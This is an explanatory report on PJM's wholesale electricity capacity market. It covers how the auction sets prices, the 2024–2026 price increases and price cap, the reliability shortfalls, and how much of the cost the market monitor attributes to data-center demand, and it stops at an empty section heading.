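# Who pays for grid expansion in PJM: data centers, capacity costs and household electricity bills

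## How PJM buys electricity and charges for it

Data centers in the eastern United States need power plants and transmission lines that do not exist yet. Under the current rules, all customers, including households whose demand has not grown, share much of the cost of supplying data centers. Regulators, governors, utilities and technology companies disagree about whether that should change and who would pay instead.

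PJM Interconnection (PJM) operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., an area with more than 67 million people by PJM's count. PJM owns no power plants or wires. Generators own the plants and sell their output. Load-serving entities, which may be utilities or competitive retailers, buy wholesale power for homes and businesses and pass on the cost. Distribution utilities own the local wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM's rules and prices, and a commission in each state regulates what utilities charge at retail.

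### Four charges in one bill

An electricity bill covers four separate things, although a customer may see only two or three lines.

| Charge | What it pays for | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity as customers use it | PJM's energy markets, under rules FERC approves |
| Capacity | Commitments to be available when supply is short | PJM's capacity auction, under rules FERC approves |
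| Transmission | High-voltage lines | FERC |
| Local distribution | Neighborhood wires and substations | The state commission |

Capacity is the least familiar of the four, and most of the dispute concerns it. It is a commitment to be able to supply power, or to cut demand, when the grid is under stress. A plant can earn capacity payments all year even if it runs for only a few hours. Household bills usually combine the costs of capacity and energy in the supply charge, so few households see capacity as a separate figure.

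*Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, by PJM's chief economist (Graf, 2026), gives two reasons why electricity needs this second payment when most goods do not. First, most customers pay flat monthly rates, so they have no reason to use less when the grid is short. Second, the grid cannot limit outages to those who did not arrange supply in advance, so everyone shares the outages in a shortage, which encourages free riding. Caps on energy prices also mean that some plants cannot earn enough from energy sales alone to stay open for the rare hours when the grid needs them. PJM therefore buys capacity on behalf of all customers and divides the cost among them.

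### How the capacity auction sets a price

PJM buys capacity for a delivery year, the twelve months starting June 1. It normally holds the main auction in May, three years before the delivery year begins, and then holds smaller auctions to adjust for changes. Past delays have shortened the lead time, and PJM held the auction for 2028/29 only about 23 months ahead.

PJM starts by forecasting peak demand. It runs statistical models on past demand, weather, economic growth and appliance use, then adjusts for large new loads that utilities report. Most data centers enter the forecast through these reports. They may arrive late or not at all, and PJM has tightened its criteria for counting them. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility commission, reports that a load addition now counts as firm if it is at least 50 MW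 and is backed by both a financial commitment and a service, construction or long-term supply commitment. PJM may leave other additions out of the auction forecast.

PJM adds a reserve margin to the forecast peak, which is extra installed capacity to cover plant breakdowns, extreme weather and forecasting errors. To set the margin, PJM simulates 40,300 years, with demand based on 31 years of weather records, and adjusts the level of reserves until supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years. The resulting margin for 2028/29 was 20 percent.

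PJM then converts installed capacity into unforced capacity, which is what the auction trades. Each megawatt of installed capacity counts as less than a megawatt of unforced capacity, depending on how much that type of plant helps in the hours when shortages are most likely. If 100 MW of eight-hour batteries reduce expected shortages as much as 70 MW of a perfectly reliable plant would, they count as 70 MW.

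Together these steps produce the reliability requirement, the amount of capacity PJM needs to meet its one-day-in-ten-years standard. In a draft revision of its capacity market manual, PJM (2026) gives a formula that, before some adjustments, comes to this:

reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation

For 2028/29, the last two factors multiply to 0.9401 and the requirement was 156,013 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Working backward, the forecast peak was about 166,000 MW and the average megawatt of installed capacity counted as 0.78. The requirement is smaller than the peak because it is measured in discounted megawatts of supply, while the peak is measured in actual megawatts of demand.

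Since customers do not bid in the auction, PJM draws a demand curve for them, which sets the price it will pay at each quantity of capacity. Under the current design, the price is at its maximum up to 99 percent of the requirement, falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and reaches zero at 106 percent. PJM derives the maximum from the estimated cost of building a new gas-fired combustion turbine, less part of what the turbine would earn from energy sales. A temporary cap and floor have overridden much of the curve since the auction for 2026/27. Before 2007, PJM used a fixed requirement, so a small surplus or shortage could move the price sharply. FERC accepted the sloping curve partly because steadier prices would make new plants cheaper to finance.

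Sellers then submit offers. Nearly all existing plants in the region must take part, which stops owners from withholding plants to raise the price. Participation is optional for companies that pay customers to cut demand. The market monitor, an independent firm called Monitoring Analytics, checks for market power, and PJM caps the offers of sellers who have it. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point is the clearing price, measured in dollars per megawatt per day (MW-day). Every accepted seller receives this price, even if it offered less. If transmission lines cannot bring enough capacity into part of the region, that part can clear at a higher price.

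Economists have long argued about whether to pay every seller the same price. Supporters say it gives sellers a reason to offer at their true cost. If PJM instead paid each seller its own offer, they argue, sellers would try to guess the clearing price and offer just below it, and large firms would guess better. Critics object that a price high enough to attract new plants also goes to every old plant that would have kept running for less. Lahvis and colleagues cite the monitor's estimate that a combined-cycle gas plant could save about $149 per MW-day in 2025 by retiring, and a solar plant about $79. Both figures are well below the 2025/26 clearing price of about $270, which gives the critics some support. But a price that covered only the upkeep of old plants would not get new ones built.

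### How suppliers share the cost

After the auction PJM divides the regional total among its zones, which mostly follow the territories of distribution utilities, in proportion to each zone's forecast peak. Inside a zone, the distribution utility assigns every customer a share of the previous summer's peak, adjusted for weather. A load-serving entity adds up the shares of its own customers, and its bill follows:

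daily charge = customers' share of peak × scaling factor × 0.9401 × zonal price

The scaling factor mainly accounts for growth since that summer. If the factor is set at 1 for simplicity, a supplier whose customers account for 100 MW of the peak owes about $30,600 a day at the 2028/29 price of $325 per MW-day, or $11.2 million over the year.

Because the forecast and the metered peak come from different dates, a data center that PJM expects in 2028 raises its zone's forecast, and so its zone's share of the cost, before it has any summer peak on record. PJM deals with this in its draft manual by adding such loads to the peak of the area where it expects them, so the suppliers in that area carry the obligation.

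The formula charges a data center for the capacity it uses, but not for its effect on the price. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that suppliers buy 100,000 MW at $50 per MW-day, and new data centers then add 5,000 MW and push the price to $100. Through their suppliers, the data centers pay about $180 million a year for their own 5,000 MW. Existing customers use no more than before, but they pay an extra $50 per MW-day on their 100,000 MW, or about $1.8 billion a year. A new buyer can raise the price for everyone in any market, but in most markets other buyers can cut back and producers can catch up fairly soon. Graf estimates that a data center takes two to three years to connect, while a power plant takes four to six years or more to build.

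### Federal and state powers

FERC and the states split responsibility for regulating the path from the auction to the household. Section 201 of the Federal Power Act (reproduced by OpenJurist) gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. With limited exceptions, it bars FERC from regulating power plants and local distribution, and it leaves retail sales to the states. PJM must file its rates and rules with FERC, so it cannot redesign the auction without FERC's approval. FERC can also open a case itself if it thinks existing rules are unjust.

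A state that dislikes the auction has limited room to work around it. New Jersey tried in 2011, after PJM warned of possible blackouts there within a few years. The legislature ordered distribution utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new plants. The plants had to sell their capacity in PJM's auction, and the utilities' customers would cover any gap between the auction price and a fixed contract price. A federal appeals court threw the program out in 2014, ruling that it in effect set a wholesale price. Two years later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar Maryland program in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*. The justices left states free to support new plants as long as payment does not depend on the plant clearing the auction. Lahvis and colleagues still consider the boundary unclear and list the legal risk among the constraints on any new long-term purchase by the state.

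Federal and state regulators also split authority over who pays. In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large loads. It said it would guard against cost shifting among transmission customers, but that states were responsible for preventing it among retail customers. The Department of Energy had wanted FERC to claim authority over connecting large loads to the transmission grid. FERC declined, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), though one commissioner warned that FERC would go further if states were slow to act. In practice, FERC can decide how much of a regional cost a utility or supplier must bear, while a state commission decides how a utility divides its costs between households and data centers.

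### Restructured and utility-owned systems

How much an auction price affects customers depends heavily on their state. In the 1990s several states in the region, including New Jersey, broke up their electric monopolies. In these restructured states, distribution utilities keep the wires, independent companies own the plants, and customers can choose a supplier. New Jersey households that don't choose one get a default service, which the distribution utilities buy through a state-supervised auction. The resulting contracts protect against swings in energy prices but have generally given no long-term protection against capacity prices, so Lahvis and colleagues describe the state's customers as "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's markets. State law also bars the commission from setting the price of competitive supply, which leaves it fewer ways to limit the effect of a sudden price increase.

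Elsewhere, a single utility owns plants and serves everyone in its territory. It can still take part in the auction, as both a buyer and a seller. If it owes 1,000 MW of capacity and its own plants clear 900 MW at $325 per megawatt-day, it pays $325,000 a day and receives $292,500. The net cost is $32,500 a day, which covers the missing 100 MW. Its customers pay for the other 900 MW through state-approved rates based on what the plants cost to build and run. This arrangement hedges against high auction prices, but it can look like a bad deal for years when prices are low. When capacity cleared below $30 for 2024/25, those customers were still paying for their plants. The protection also shrinks if new data centers add demand faster than the utility adds supply.

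A utility of this kind can leave the auction by showing PJM that it has enough capacity for all its customers. Utilities that did so supplied about 7 percent of the capacity committed for 2028/29. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, left the auction for 2022/23 and was back for 2025/26, the first year of high prices. New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland also considered leaving. But the option is open only where one company supplies all the capacity in a territory, so customers in those states would have lost at least part of their right to choose a supplier.

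Multiplying the capacity cleared for 2028/29 by its price gives $16.4 billion a year. PJM cautions that this is not the total cost to customers, because those who own plants or hold long-term contracts do not pay the auction price on that part of their supply. PJM's market design assumed that most customers would have such protection, but Graf writes that it was "never consistently put in place". For a long time, going without it was sensible because capacity was plentiful and suppliers who bought it a year at a time paid less than those who had locked in a price.

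## The capacity auctions of 2024 to 2026, the price cap and the shortage

PJM's July 2024 auction for 2025/26 capacity cleared at $269.92 per MW-day, more than nine times the previous year's price of $28.92. The three auctions since then have all cleared at a price cap, and the last two left PJM with less capacity than its reliability standard requires. PJM lists the results as follows.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought (MW) | Total value | Reserve margin |
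|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 134,205 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 134,478 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 138,318 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

These prices are for the region as a whole. Some zones cleared at higher prices in the first two auctions, so those totals are larger than price times quantity. For 2025/26 the highest local price was $466.35, according to a complaint by the Joint Consumer Advocates, which represents customers in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Washington, D.C. The quantities in the first two rows are not comparable, because between the two auctions PJM changed its method of discounting plants and Dominion rejoined with its demand and plants.

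### Why the price jumped in 2024

Data center demand accounts for much of the jump, but supply also shrank. The reserve margin fell from 20.4 to 18.5 percent, while PJM's target stayed just under 18 percent. The demand curve is steep near the requirement, so the price can multiply when a small surplus disappears. For 2024/25, power plants and companies that cut demand offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM bought. For the following year, the excess was about 1,000 MW.

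Plant retirements had used up part of the surplus. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts closures between 2011 and 2023 at about 54,000 MW, roughly the size of New York State's whole fleet. The closures did little harm for most of those years because new gas plants replaced old coal plants and demand was flat. PJM believes this turnover used up the region's surplus just before data center demand arrived. Generating capacity inside the region fell by about 5,000 MW between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26 alone, before any discount for reliability.

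PJM also changed how it calculates the discount. It used to credit a gas or coal plant according to the plant's own average rate of breakdowns. The current method, which took effect with 2025/26, is based on the hours when a shortage is most likely and allows for many plants failing together, as they can in a severe cold spell. The gas capacity that PJM counted fell from about 83,300 MW to 66,400 MW, and solar fell from 4,200 MW to 1,300 MW. Most of that drop is a change of units, since PJM now states its requirement in the same discounted megawatts. But PJM estimates that the new method and related rule changes removed about 2,600 MW of supply, or close to 2 percent of what it bought. It argues that those megawatts were never as reliable as the old method implied, and that switching earlier would have warned investors sooner.

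The research firm SemiAnalysis, which spent six months rebuilding PJM's reliability model, disputes the new numbers. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells access to the rebuilt model and shares its method only with subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. PJM points to a review by the consultancy E3 that supports the new way of crediting plants. That answers general criticism of the method, but the inputs could still be wrong even if the method is sound.

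The most contested cause was the treatment of plants that PJM keeps open for reliability. When an owner wants to close a plant that the local grid still needs, PJM arranges for the owner to keep it running until new transmission lines are ready, under a separate contract that customers pay for. Owners did not have to offer these plants in the July 2024 auction, so customers could pay to keep a plant open and also pay a capacity price set as if it had closed. The plants would still be running in the year the auction covered, though there is a case for leaving them out, since they will close eventually and the region needs replacements.

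The Sierra Club and four other groups challenged the practice at FERC in September 2024. The following month, PJM (2024) asked FERC to delay the next four auctions by about six months because of the complaint, which is one reason the later auctions took place so close to their delivery years. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, in *PJM’s fixes to broken capacity market fall short*, estimated that Talen Energy may have gained more than $300 million from the July 2024 auction. Talen owned two of the plants in question, Brandon Shores and Wagner, and other plants that earned the higher price. Consumer advocates, who also blamed weak market-power controls, later asked FERC to order a rerun of the auction. Utility Dive reported that a rerun could lead to more than $5 billion in refunds.

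PJM still lists the price as $269.92, but in recent auctions it has begun offering some of these plants itself, at a price of zero, and crediting the revenue to the customers who pay for them. Prices reached the cap anyway, so leaving the plants out may explain part of the 2024 price but can't explain the later ones.

### The price collar

Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed his own complaint against PJM's capacity rules on December 30, 2024. He and PJM settled in January 2025, and FERC accepted the resulting price cap and floor in April, in time for the 2026/27 auction. The cap and floor originally covered two delivery years.

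Although people usually quote it as $325 and $175, the collar consists of two fixed amounts per megawatt of installed capacity, $256.75 and $138.25 a day. PJM converts them into unforced capacity by dividing by the accreditation of a new gas turbine:

cap = $256.75 ÷ accreditation of a gas turbine

The turbine counted for 78 percent of its installed capacity in the 2026/27 auction, 77 percent in the next and 79 percent in the one after. These percentages give caps of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00, and each auction cleared at its cap. The price fell slightly in July 2026 because the turbine's percentage rose, so the fall does not mean that capacity had become less scarce. The floor was meant to reassure investors that prices would not collapse again, but it has not affected the price so far.

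The argument for a cap depends on timing. PJM held the 2027/28 auction about 18 months before the delivery year, and nobody can plan and build a large power plant in that time, so a higher price would mostly have gone to existing plants. In Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, says the reason for the collar was concern about whether developers could build in time to take advantage of a higher price.

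That worry persisted in early 2026. According to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026), the board asked for views on keeping the collar, and the White House and all 13 governors supported an extension. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel told FERC that the cap was indispensable as long as data centers could be built faster than the power plants needed to supply them. FERC approved the extension in April 2026, so the collar now runs through 2029/30.

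PJM had published objections to the cap in the shortfall report three days before its board announced the decision. PJM wrote that the cap was based on outdated estimates of what a new plant costs, and that owners with higher costs had offered above the cap and failed to sell. It added that capacity prices in neighboring regions were sometimes higher than the cap, which gives owners a reason to sell there instead.

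About 810 MW of year-round capacity went unsold in the 2027/28 auction, and about 77 MW in the 2028/29 auction. Even if the price cap was the only reason, it accounts for only about an eighth of the first year's shortfall and about 1 percent of the second's. The figures exclude any plant that a developer never proposed because of the cap, so they show only its immediate effect.

### How much the cap saved

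PJM reran the capped auctions with the same offers to estimate what they would have cost without the collar. For 2028/29, the price would have been $554.72 per MW-day across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, where transmission limits would have kept out cheaper capacity. The total cost would have been $29.7 billion, about $13.3 billion more than the actual result, and PJM would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. For 2027/28, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives a price of $529.80 in most of the region, an extra cost of $9.9 billion and about 800 MW of additional capacity.

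Other estimates cover different auctions and do not all measure the same thing.

| Who | Auctions | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2027/28 | $9.9 billion | A rerun of actual offers without the collar |
| PJM | 2028/29 | $13.3 billion | A rerun of actual offers without the collar |
| Market monitor | 2026/27 and 2027/28 | $13.1 billion | A rerun without the collar |
| Pennsylvania | 2026/27 and 2027/28 | $18.2 billion | Apparently the highest possible price for 2026/27 |
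| Pennsylvania | All four through 2029/30 | About $45 billion | Includes a forecast for an auction not yet held |

The monitor's and Pennsylvania's estimates of what the price cap saved across the same two auctions differ by about $5 billion, probably because of the 2026/27 auction. The monitor's total includes about $3.2 billion for that year. Pennsylvania's statement, as Power Magazine reported it, gave only a combined figure. If the state used PJM's $9.9 billion for 2027/28, it must have attributed about $8.3 billion in savings to the cap for 2026/27. That would require a price of nearly $500 per MW-day without the cap, about the most the auction rules would otherwise have allowed. PJM's rerun for that year produced a price of $388.57. Pennsylvania therefore seems to have compared the capped price with the highest possible price, while the monitor compared it with the price that sellers'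 offers would have produced. The monitor's figure is the better estimate of what customers avoided paying.

The $45 billion figure has even less support. Adding the $13.3 billion for 2028/29 to Pennsylvania's earlier figure gives $31.5 billion, so the remaining $13.5 billion or so has to come from the 2029/30 auction, which PJM has not yet held.

Even careful estimates of the cap's savings are limited because PJM does not know what sellers would have offered without the cap. Savings on actual bills are also smaller than the change in auction value, because some customers' supply is not exposed to the auction price. The cap clearly reduced what the owners of existing plants earned, but they have still done well. Constellation Energy, the largest of the three big sellers that published their results, stands to earn about $2.2 billion from the 2028/29 auction at the capped price.

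### Two auctions below the reliability requirement

PJM (2025) reported that the 2026/27 auction met the requirement with 139 MW to spare. The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first in which the region as a whole fell short. PJM initially put the gap at 6,623 MW, then revised it to about 6,517 MW after allowing for some customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices are high. The gap for 2028/29 was 6,831 MW, about 4 percent of the requirement.

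The two shortfalls are similar in size but had different causes. For 2027/28, PJM added about 5,250 MW to its forecast peak, mostly for large loads, and raised its reserve target to 20 percent, while supply barely changed. For 2028/29, the forecast rose by only about 1,400 MW, and PJM bought 3,700 MW more capacity in the auction. But much of the increase in capacity came from higher accreditation of existing plants. Higher accreditation also raises the requirement, because PJM multiplies the forecast by average accreditation, so the gap hardly changed.

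With a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, the region would still have installed capacity well above its forecast peak, so neither result means that blackouts will happen. But a smaller margin means that a less extreme combination of bad weather and breakdowns could force PJM to cut power. PJM (2026) describes this as operating with slimmer reserves and more risk. PJM plans for outages on one day in ten years and has not said how much more often it would expect them with a smaller margin, so the danger is hard to judge.

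The risk of a shortage is also shifting toward winter. Data centers use nearly the same amount of power all year, which brings the winter peak closer to the summer one, and PJM expects winter demand to grow faster than summer demand over the next 20 years. Solar panels produce little power at dawn in January, so adding enough solar to cover a summer gap could still leave much of the winter gap.

The gap also depends on forecasts that may be wrong. PJM planned a separate purchase of long-term capacity, the backstop procurement, with an initial target of about 6,800 MW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads in the fall of 2026, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW. If the new forecasts are right, much of the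 shortage came from counting data centers that were not going to come online on time, and customers would still have to pay the prices that the earlier forecasts helped set.

This is why the next auction, for 2029/30, is disputed. PJM scheduled it for December 9, 2026. PJM had already asked FERC for permission to leave new large loads out of the demand curve, starting with that auction, unless they bring their own supply. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until data centers were out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC for a separate auction for data center demand.

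Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports arguments for and against the delay. PJM's board chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that a delay days before the auction would disrupt the market, that the cap already protects customers and that buying less capacity could weaken reliability. The advocates replied that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year, longer than it had for its recent auctions. Their argument on timing is stronger, since PJM held the 2027/28 auction only 18 months before its delivery year. Conboy's point about reliability is harder to dismiss, because PJM would have bought too little capacity if the expected data centers were built.

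### Why record prices brought few new plants

Additions of new supply have so far shrunk from one auction to the next, even though high prices should attract more. New plants and upgrades added about 2,700 MW in the 2026/27 auction, 774 MW in the next and 525 MW in July 2026. Those 525 MW, of which 317 came from new generation and the rest from upgrades, were less than half a percent of what PJM bought.

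The simplest explanation is that new plants take years to connect to the grid. PJM estimates that any plant due to run by June 2027 probably applied to connect between 2015 and 2021, so its developers made their decisions when capacity was cheap. For years PJM studied applications one at a time and built up a long backlog. It now studies them in groups and expects new applications to take one to two years. A plant proposed in response to the July 2024 price would have had almost no chance of being ready for any of the auctions held so far.

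PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. Projects totaling about 57,000 MW have finished its studies and have signed or received connection agreements, yet many are not under construction. Since 2020, developers have given up signed agreements for about 24,000 MW, more than half of it gas. PJM has an interest in this account because critics have long blamed its queue for the shortage. The figures do show that a connection agreement is not enough to get a plant built, but the earlier delays may still have done harm. A developer that waited five years for an agreement could have found that turbines and loans cost far more than when it applied.

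Permitting problems stop some of these projects. PJM attributes 29 percent of the changes to construction schedules since 2023 to permitting. It also cites an estimate by the Sabin Center, a climate law institute at Columbia University, that developers cancel at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects while seeking site approval. Local opposition and restrictive zoning are common reasons.

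Equipment shortages have lengthened the wait for a gas turbine, or for the large transformer that connects a plant to the grid, from about 18 months to between three and four years. That is longer than the notice an auction gives even on its normal schedule, so a company that orders its turbine only after winning a capacity commitment is likely to be late. The builders who can respond are mostly those who have already reserved equipment.

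Equipment has also become more expensive. Graf estimates that the cost of building a combined-cycle gas plant, the more efficient kind, has roughly doubled, while the cost of a simpler combustion turbine has risen by over 50 percent. The consulting firm Brattle estimated in *Draft Quadrennial Review Recommendations* (2025) that a new combustion turbine would need about $513 per MW-day from the capacity market, on top of its earnings from energy sales. The price cap is less than two-thirds of that. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, an energy consultancy, told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable.

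Even $513 might not be enough if it lasted for only one year, because a plant takes decades to pay for itself. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas puts the cost of building a new combined-cycle plant at about $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 million per megawatt. At the cap of $325 per MW-day, a megawatt earns $118,625 in a year, which would cover about 4 percent of that cost, and somewhat less after the reliability discount. The plant would also earn money from selling energy, but a lender still has to guess capacity prices for the next 15 or 20 years, and the last five prices have ranged from about $29 to $333. Lahvis and colleagues note that PJM itself now considers one-year commitments incompatible with securing enough capacity.

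Rule changes add to the risk. In recent years PJM has revised its limits on sellers' offers and its method of crediting plants, and any such change can alter what a plant earns after its owner has paid for it. The collar, another such change, holds the price below the cost of new supply and leads investors to expect that governments will step in when prices get high.

The price cap can't explain much of the decline in new capacity so far, because developers made most of their decisions before it existed, and the rerun without it produced almost no extra supply for 2028/29. The cap may have a much larger effect on plants that could open in the 2030s. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, points out that the latest round of connection requests includes 811 projects totaling about 220,000 MW. This suggests that developers are still interested. But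 an application costs far less than a power plant, and many earlier projects got much further before their developers dropped them.

Cutting demand should be a faster alternative, since it doesn't require a turbine. Yet the amount that companies offered to cut also fell slightly in July 2026, to about 7,000 MW, and construction delays can't explain that drop. Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, told Utility Dive that something must be wrong if a cheap and quick resource shrinks while prices are this high.

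### PJM's May 2026 paper

In January 2026, PJM's board asked for a review of whether the market's basic assumptions still held. PJM responded in May with *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*. In the announcement, its chief executive, David Mills, said that the current situation is not tenable (PJM, 2026).

The paper's main argument is that the capacity market has fallen into a "credibility trap". A shortage pushes up the price, which is supposed to attract investment. But many customers have no long-term contracts, so they feel the increase almost at once, long before any new plant can open. Governments then come under pressure to hold prices down. Investors therefore stop counting on high prices and do not build, so the shortage continues. Graf expects the transition to last about a decade.

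Events since 2024 fit well with the claim that high prices lead to political intervention. Prices rose in the July 2024 auction, a governor filed a complaint that December, and a price cap followed within a year of the auction. It is harder to establish that the prospect of intervention deters new supply, because queues and turbine shortages would have kept it low anyway. There are signs, though, that market participants expect more intervention. After the July 2026 auction, Jefferies analysts predicted reforms that would pay plants closer to their continuing operating costs, at much lower prices. An investor who believes that forecast has little reason to build a plant based on today's price.

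PJM did not choose a solution. It set out three paths:

| Path | Main change | Main difficulty | PJM's timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stabilized markets | Most demand must have long-term supply before the auction | Customers take on more of the investment risk | 2 to 4 years |
| B, differential reliability | Some customers lose power before others in a shortage | Regulators must decide who comes first | Partly near-term |
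| C, energy market transition | Plants earn more from energy and less from capacity | Energy prices must be free to rise sharply in emergencies | About a decade |

Path A would keep one reliability standard for everyone. Suppliers might have to show that they hold enough long-term contracts, or PJM could buy capacity on their behalf for several years at a time. Auction prices would still be high in a shortage, but most customers would not pay them because they would already have locked in a price. The weakness is that whoever signed for 15 years of extra capacity would have to keep paying for it even if the data centers never arrived. Customers would also have to negotiate these contracts during a shortage, when sellers have the most power. PJM acknowledges this and says the change would need a transition period.

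Under Path B, PJM would accept that there may not be enough capacity for everyone. PJM had already begun work on the most immediate version, in which new large loads that bring no supply of their own would lose power before existing customers. Further versions could let states choose different levels of reliability, or set different levels for different classes of customer. These would need FERC, state commissions and legislatures to agree, which PJM expects to take years.

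Path C would let energy prices rise much higher in an emergency and require suppliers to hold long-term energy contracts to protect customers from the spikes. PJM thinks banks would lend more readily against such contracts, because energy is a standard product with established markets, while a rule change can wipe out the value of capacity. Paths A and C both depend on mandatory long-term contracts, and PJM considers curtailment rules necessary under every path.

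Critics have used the argument against PJM's own plans. In a presentation at a PJM meeting in June, Shanker (2026) quoted the paper's admission that prices would have to stay at or above the cost of new entry "for an extended period" to attract supply. He argued that the backstop procurement could stop the investment that had begun to appear, and that PJM could not claim ignorance after describing the problem so clearly. His argument holds if investors would build on the strength of auction prices alone. If they need long contracts first, as PJM believes, waiting for the market to recover its credibility could leave reserves thin for a long time.

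There may not be much time to settle this. Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance* contrasts PJM's deliberate pace with FERC's pressure to act faster. PJM held workshops on its own paper over the summer of 2026, and even Path A would take two to four years. The collar expires with the 2029/30 delivery year. PJM plans to hold the 2030/31 auction in May 2027, and that auction will have no temporary cap unless FERC approves another extension or a replacement by then.

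## How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centers. To get this figure, it reran each auction as if the data centers did not exist. The reruns are good evidence that data centers are the main reason prices rose. But the $29.4 billion includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, and since the second of these auctions the price collar has made the data centers' effect look smaller than it was.

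### Rerunning the auctions without data centers

The monitor reruns the auction with the sellers' actual offers but takes data centers out of the forecast peak. With less demand, the demand curve meets the offers at a lower price. The monitor then subtracts the total payments in the rerun from the total in the real auction and attributes the difference to data centers.

One kind of rerun removes every data center, including those already operating. The other removes only growth in data center demand, which the American Public Power Association, a group of publicly owned utilities, describes as demand from new data centers plus growth at existing ones. The dollar amounts below come from the reruns with no data centers.

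| Delivery year | Data center growth in forecast (MW) | All data centers in forecast (MW) | Cost attributed to all data centers | Increase over the rerun | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 4,654 | 7,927 | $9.3 billion | 174.3% | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 7,892 | 11,993 | $7.3 billion | 82.1% | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 13,018 | 17,071 | $6.5 billion | 65.5% | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16,436 | 21,470 | $6.3 billion | About 62% | 38% |

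The costs for the first three years come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The demand figures and the 2028/29 result come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a set of slides presented in July. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, told Utility Dive that month that a full analysis of the latest auction would follow within a few weeks.

Utility Dive reported that data centers were responsible for 38 percent of the cost of the July 2026 auction, while Carrier Management (2026) reported that they had raised costs by more than 60 percent. Both percentages are based on the same $6.3 billion attributed to data centers, which is 38 percent of the actual $16.4 billion cost and 62 percent of the $10.1 billion cost without data centers.

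The totals after three auctions differ because Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) counts all data centers, which gives $23.1 billion out of $47.2 billion, while Utility Dive counted only growth, which gives $21.3 billion. Utility Dive also attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to unbuilt data centers. That is roughly right, but the monitor's definition of growth includes expansion at existing sites, some of which was probably using power before the auction.

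Customers got very little extra capacity for their higher payments. Lahvis and colleagues compared the monitor's results for the first three auctions with the amount of capacity PJM bought. Data centers raised payments by 174.3, 82.1 and 65.5 percent, but the quantity of capacity by only 1.7, 0.7 and 1.0 percent. Sellers had little more capacity to offer, so most of the extra money went to plants that would have sold their capacity anyway.

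### Why a small increase in demand costs so much

New data centers raise the capacity price for everyone, and the effect can be large. Here is an invented example with a price jump closer to the one in 2024. Suppose PJM needs 100,000 MW and the price is $50 per MW-day, so capacity costs $1.83 billion a year. New data centers then raise demand to 103,000 MW, and because few plants are left to meet it, the price rises to $270. The 3 percent increase in demand has raised the yearly cost more than fivefold, to $10.15 billion.

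About $0.3 billion of the $8.3 billion increase pays for the added 3,000 MW. The other $8.0 billion comes from paying $220 more per day for each of the original 100,000 MW.

The monitor's estimates combine these two parts, so they overstate what data centers cost everyone else. A rough correction is to subtract what data centers pay themselves. For 2028/29, they make up 21,470 MW of a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW, or 13 percent. If they pay 13 percent of the $16.4 billion, or $2.1 billion, other customers pay about $4.2 billion of the monitor's $6.3 billion. In the 2025/26 auction, data centers were only 5 percent of the peak, so other customers' part was about $8.6 billion of the $9.3 billion. The same calculation for all four auctions gives roughly $24 billion of the $29.4 billion.

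This correction assumes that PJM charges data centers in proportion to their share of the peak and that developers build every data center in the forecast. If some never open, other customers will pay more than the corrected figure. "Other customers" includes factories, offices and shops as well as households, and some of them are not fully exposed to the auction price.

### Other causes of the same price increase

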